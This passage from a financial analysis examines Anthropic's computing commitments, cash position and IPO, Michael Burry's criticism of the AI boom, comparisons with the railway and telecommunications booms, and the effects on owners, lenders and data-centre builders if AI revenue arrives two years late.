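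The setback probably has a lot to do with Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases of computing power, which came to $5 billion in the quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If that computing power cost 50% more than it would have under long contracts, Anthropic could have saved about $1.7 billion by using them, and its revenue per dollar would have returned to 2.1. A customer that buys in a hurry because demand exceeded its plans is in a much better position than one with idle chips.

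Anthropic's cash flow was also positive. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half of the year, and it spent only $482 million on capital expenditure. It still reported a loss of $80 billion, but nearly all of this was a non-cash accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as the shares became more valuable.

Anthropic's capital expenditure won't stay so low. Tully says it plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies operate, and estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Anthropic will then have to find more of the money before its customers pay, as hyperscalers do now.

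### Burry's criticism

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, thinks the filing shows that the whole AI boom is "catastrophically vulnerable". *Wow, Morgan Stanley is actually telling the truth! We must be close* (Mark, 2026) reproduces his reasons from a social-media account that follows Burry. Anthropic owes $537 billion for computing power, half of it to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Pending deals could raise the total to $800 billion, about 12 times Anthropic's yearly revenue of $65 billion. The company's quarterly growth has slowed from 144% to 46%, while its computing costs rose 78%.

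The multiple of 12 includes the pending deals. Without them, it is about eight. Both multiples compare one year of revenue with bills that fall due over many years. It would be more useful to compare each year's bills with that year's revenue.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's long-term contracts commit it to pay $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028, before counting leases that haven't started. With those leases and other later commitments, it expects to pay about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. Its total commitments for that year are $69.8 billion. The $24 billion difference is roughly the cost of eight months of SpaceX capacity at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice from early 2027.

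If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year, the company would run short by about $23 billion in the first year. It would owe suppliers $69.8 billion, and its other costs, excluding stock compensation, would be about $21 billion if they stayed at the third-quarter level. The $21 billion follows from the 11% adjusted operating margin that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for that quarter.

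Anthropic could afford that. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before it went public, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the November share sale raised $81.3 billion. With about $200 billion, Anthropic could survive a slowdown of a year or two, but a longer one would be much more dangerous because its bills keep rising. Mowshowitz, who read the same prospectus far more favourably than Burry did, calls the company profitable and notes that it has spent very little of the money it has raised. He also expects it to need more computing power than it has ordered.

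Anthropic could cancel or avoid some of its commitments in a slowdown, but most are firm. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which it must pay 70%, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. A later version of the filing lists $213.8 billion of commitments that either depend on a supplier obtaining finance, buildings or permits, or include a right to terminate.

Burry's criticism applies most strongly to Anthropic's suppliers. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have no public credit rating and couldn't finance large data centres alone. They rent from hyperscalers, which can borrow the money because they have good credit. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose expected revenue and still owe whatever they had borrowed to serve Anthropic. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn makes that risk real.

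Investors were willing to take the risk in November, when Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion and beat the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares rose on their first day even as American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. Selling shares is the safest way for a company to finance a long wait, because it doesn't have to repay shareholders if revenue is late. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues thought that selling shares might be too slow and expensive for AI companies. It hasn't been for the two most sought-after ones, although a less popular company might struggle to do the same.

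### Railways and telecommunications

BCG claims greater resilience than in earlier booms. Van Nieuwerburgh measures the size of those booms by average yearly investment relative to the American economy.

| Boom | Years | Investment, % of American GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecommunications and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
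| AI, March draft | 2025–2032 | 2.8 |
| AI, September draft | 2025–2032 | 3.6 |

In either draft, the AI build-out would be the largest of these booms, and roughly four times the size of the telecommunications boom.

Aldasoro and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, that the AI boom is not particularly large. They put it at about half the size of the rise in American technology investment in the 1990s and less than a fifth of Japan's property boom in the 1980s. They measure how much investment rose as a share of GDP, using data up to mid-2025, while Van Nieuwerburgh includes projections to 2032. Their 1990s figure also covers all the computers and software that businesses bought. Their comparison was fair for what companies had built by mid-2025, but hyperscalers have since roughly doubled their spending.

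Borrowing caused much of the damage in the earlier booms. American railways raised much of their money from bonds. In 1873 the banker Jay Cooke failed while trying to sell the Northern Pacific's bonds, and a panic followed. The telecommunications companies WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002 with debts they couldn't pay. The hyperscalers are much stronger than these companies were. Meta's debt at the end of 2025 was 25% of its capital at book value and only 4% at market value, and its advertising business would keep earning money if AI fell short of expectations. On borrowing, BCG's claim holds for the hyperscalers, but it doesn't extend to neoclouds or to ventures such as Beignet.

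The earlier booms produced longer-lasting assets. Railway track and fibre-optic cable last for decades, so when the first owners failed, others bought the lines cheaply and used them once traffic grew. Two-thirds of the money in an AI campus goes on equipment that may last only five years. If customers arrive ten years late, the buildings and power connections will still be useful, but the chips will probably need replacing.

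An AI glut would probably end sooner than a fibre glut, because surplus chips wear out within a few years, while surplus fibre can hold down prices for many. The chips' short life also means that more of the original investment would be wasted. PIMCO, a large bond investor, concludes from railways and telecommunications that a technology can transform the economy and still lead to overinvestment and uneven returns.

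### If revenue arrives two years late

BCG says the industry would need $2.6 trillion in revenue in 2030. If revenue is growing by 50% a year, a company two years behind its plan takes in only 44% of what it expected. So if the industry didn't reach $2.6 trillion until 2032, it would collect less than $1.2 trillion in 2030, and many chips would be idle.

Owners short of customers would first cut their prices. They could cut them a long way before it made sense to switch the chips off, because running costs are only $1.2 billion of the $10.1 billion a year that a one-gigawatt campus needs for a 10% return. Corporate buyers would benefit from such a price war.

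If the campus earns half the planned amount for two years and the full amount afterwards, the investors' return over the first five years falls from 10% to about 3%, assuming the buildings keep their value. An owner who paid cash would still not lose money.

An owner that borrowed could be in serious trouble. Suppose it borrowed $20 billion against the chips for five years and $10 billion against the buildings for twenty, all at 6.5%. It would owe lenders $5.72 billion a year. In each slow year it would have only $3.85 billion after running costs, leaving it almost $1.9 billion short. Microsoft could make up the difference from its other businesses. A neocloud would have to persuade its lenders to wait or its shareholders to put in more money.

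Write-downs depend on how much revenue owners expect. After two years, the $28 billion of equipment would still be on the books at about $17 billion. An owner that knew full revenue was a year away could expect to recover that amount and would write nothing down, but no owner would know this at the time. If the owner expected revenue to stay at half the plan, the equipment would bring in only about $7 billion over its last three years, and the owner would write off roughly $10 billion. Under American accounting rules, it couldn't reverse the loss when customers arrived. A two-year delay could therefore lead to write-downs on part of the $3.5 trillion that Gartner considers exposed, even if demand later recovered.

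If the neocloud made its payments for two years and then stopped, it would still owe $12.7 billion on the chips. A forced sale during a glut might bring half their book value, or $8.4 billion, and the lender would lose about a third of what it was owed.

Most private credit funds could absorb such losses. Aldasoro and colleagues found that only about a fifth of funds lend to AI-related companies and that these loans make up about 5% of the average fund's lending. Losing a third of those loans would cost the average fund less than 2% of its lending. Funds that specialise in AI would lose far more, and the BIS warns that banks could be affected too, because they provide credit lines to the companies that own data centres.

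The delay might not affect Hyperion's bondholders, because Meta's first lease runs from 2029 to 2033 and it couldn't leave until after the late revenue had arrived. Elsewhere, Van Nieuwerburgh expects that hyperscalers short of work would move it from rented data centres into their own. Landlords whose leases expired during the slow years would lose their tenants when replacements were hardest to find.

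Builders would then cancel projects they had planned but not finished. Lenders who had just lost money would demand higher interest or refuse to lend, and some suppliers would be unable to build the capacity they had promised. About $209.5 billion of Anthropic's $213.8 billion in conditional commitments falls after September 2027, so it might never owe much of that money. Cancellations would also help the surviving data centres by limiting competition. At BCG's $15 billion per gigawatt, the industry would need $750 billion less revenue a year if it left 50 gigawatts unbuilt.

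Chip makers and construction firms would lose those orders immediately. In the earlier booms that Aldasoro and colleagues studied, GDP growth averaged more than one percentage point lower in the year after the boom than during it, and it fell most after the American technology boom of the 1990s. A slowdown on that scale would squeeze the corporate budgets that BCG expects to supply 70% of AI revenue, and could lengthen the two-year delay.
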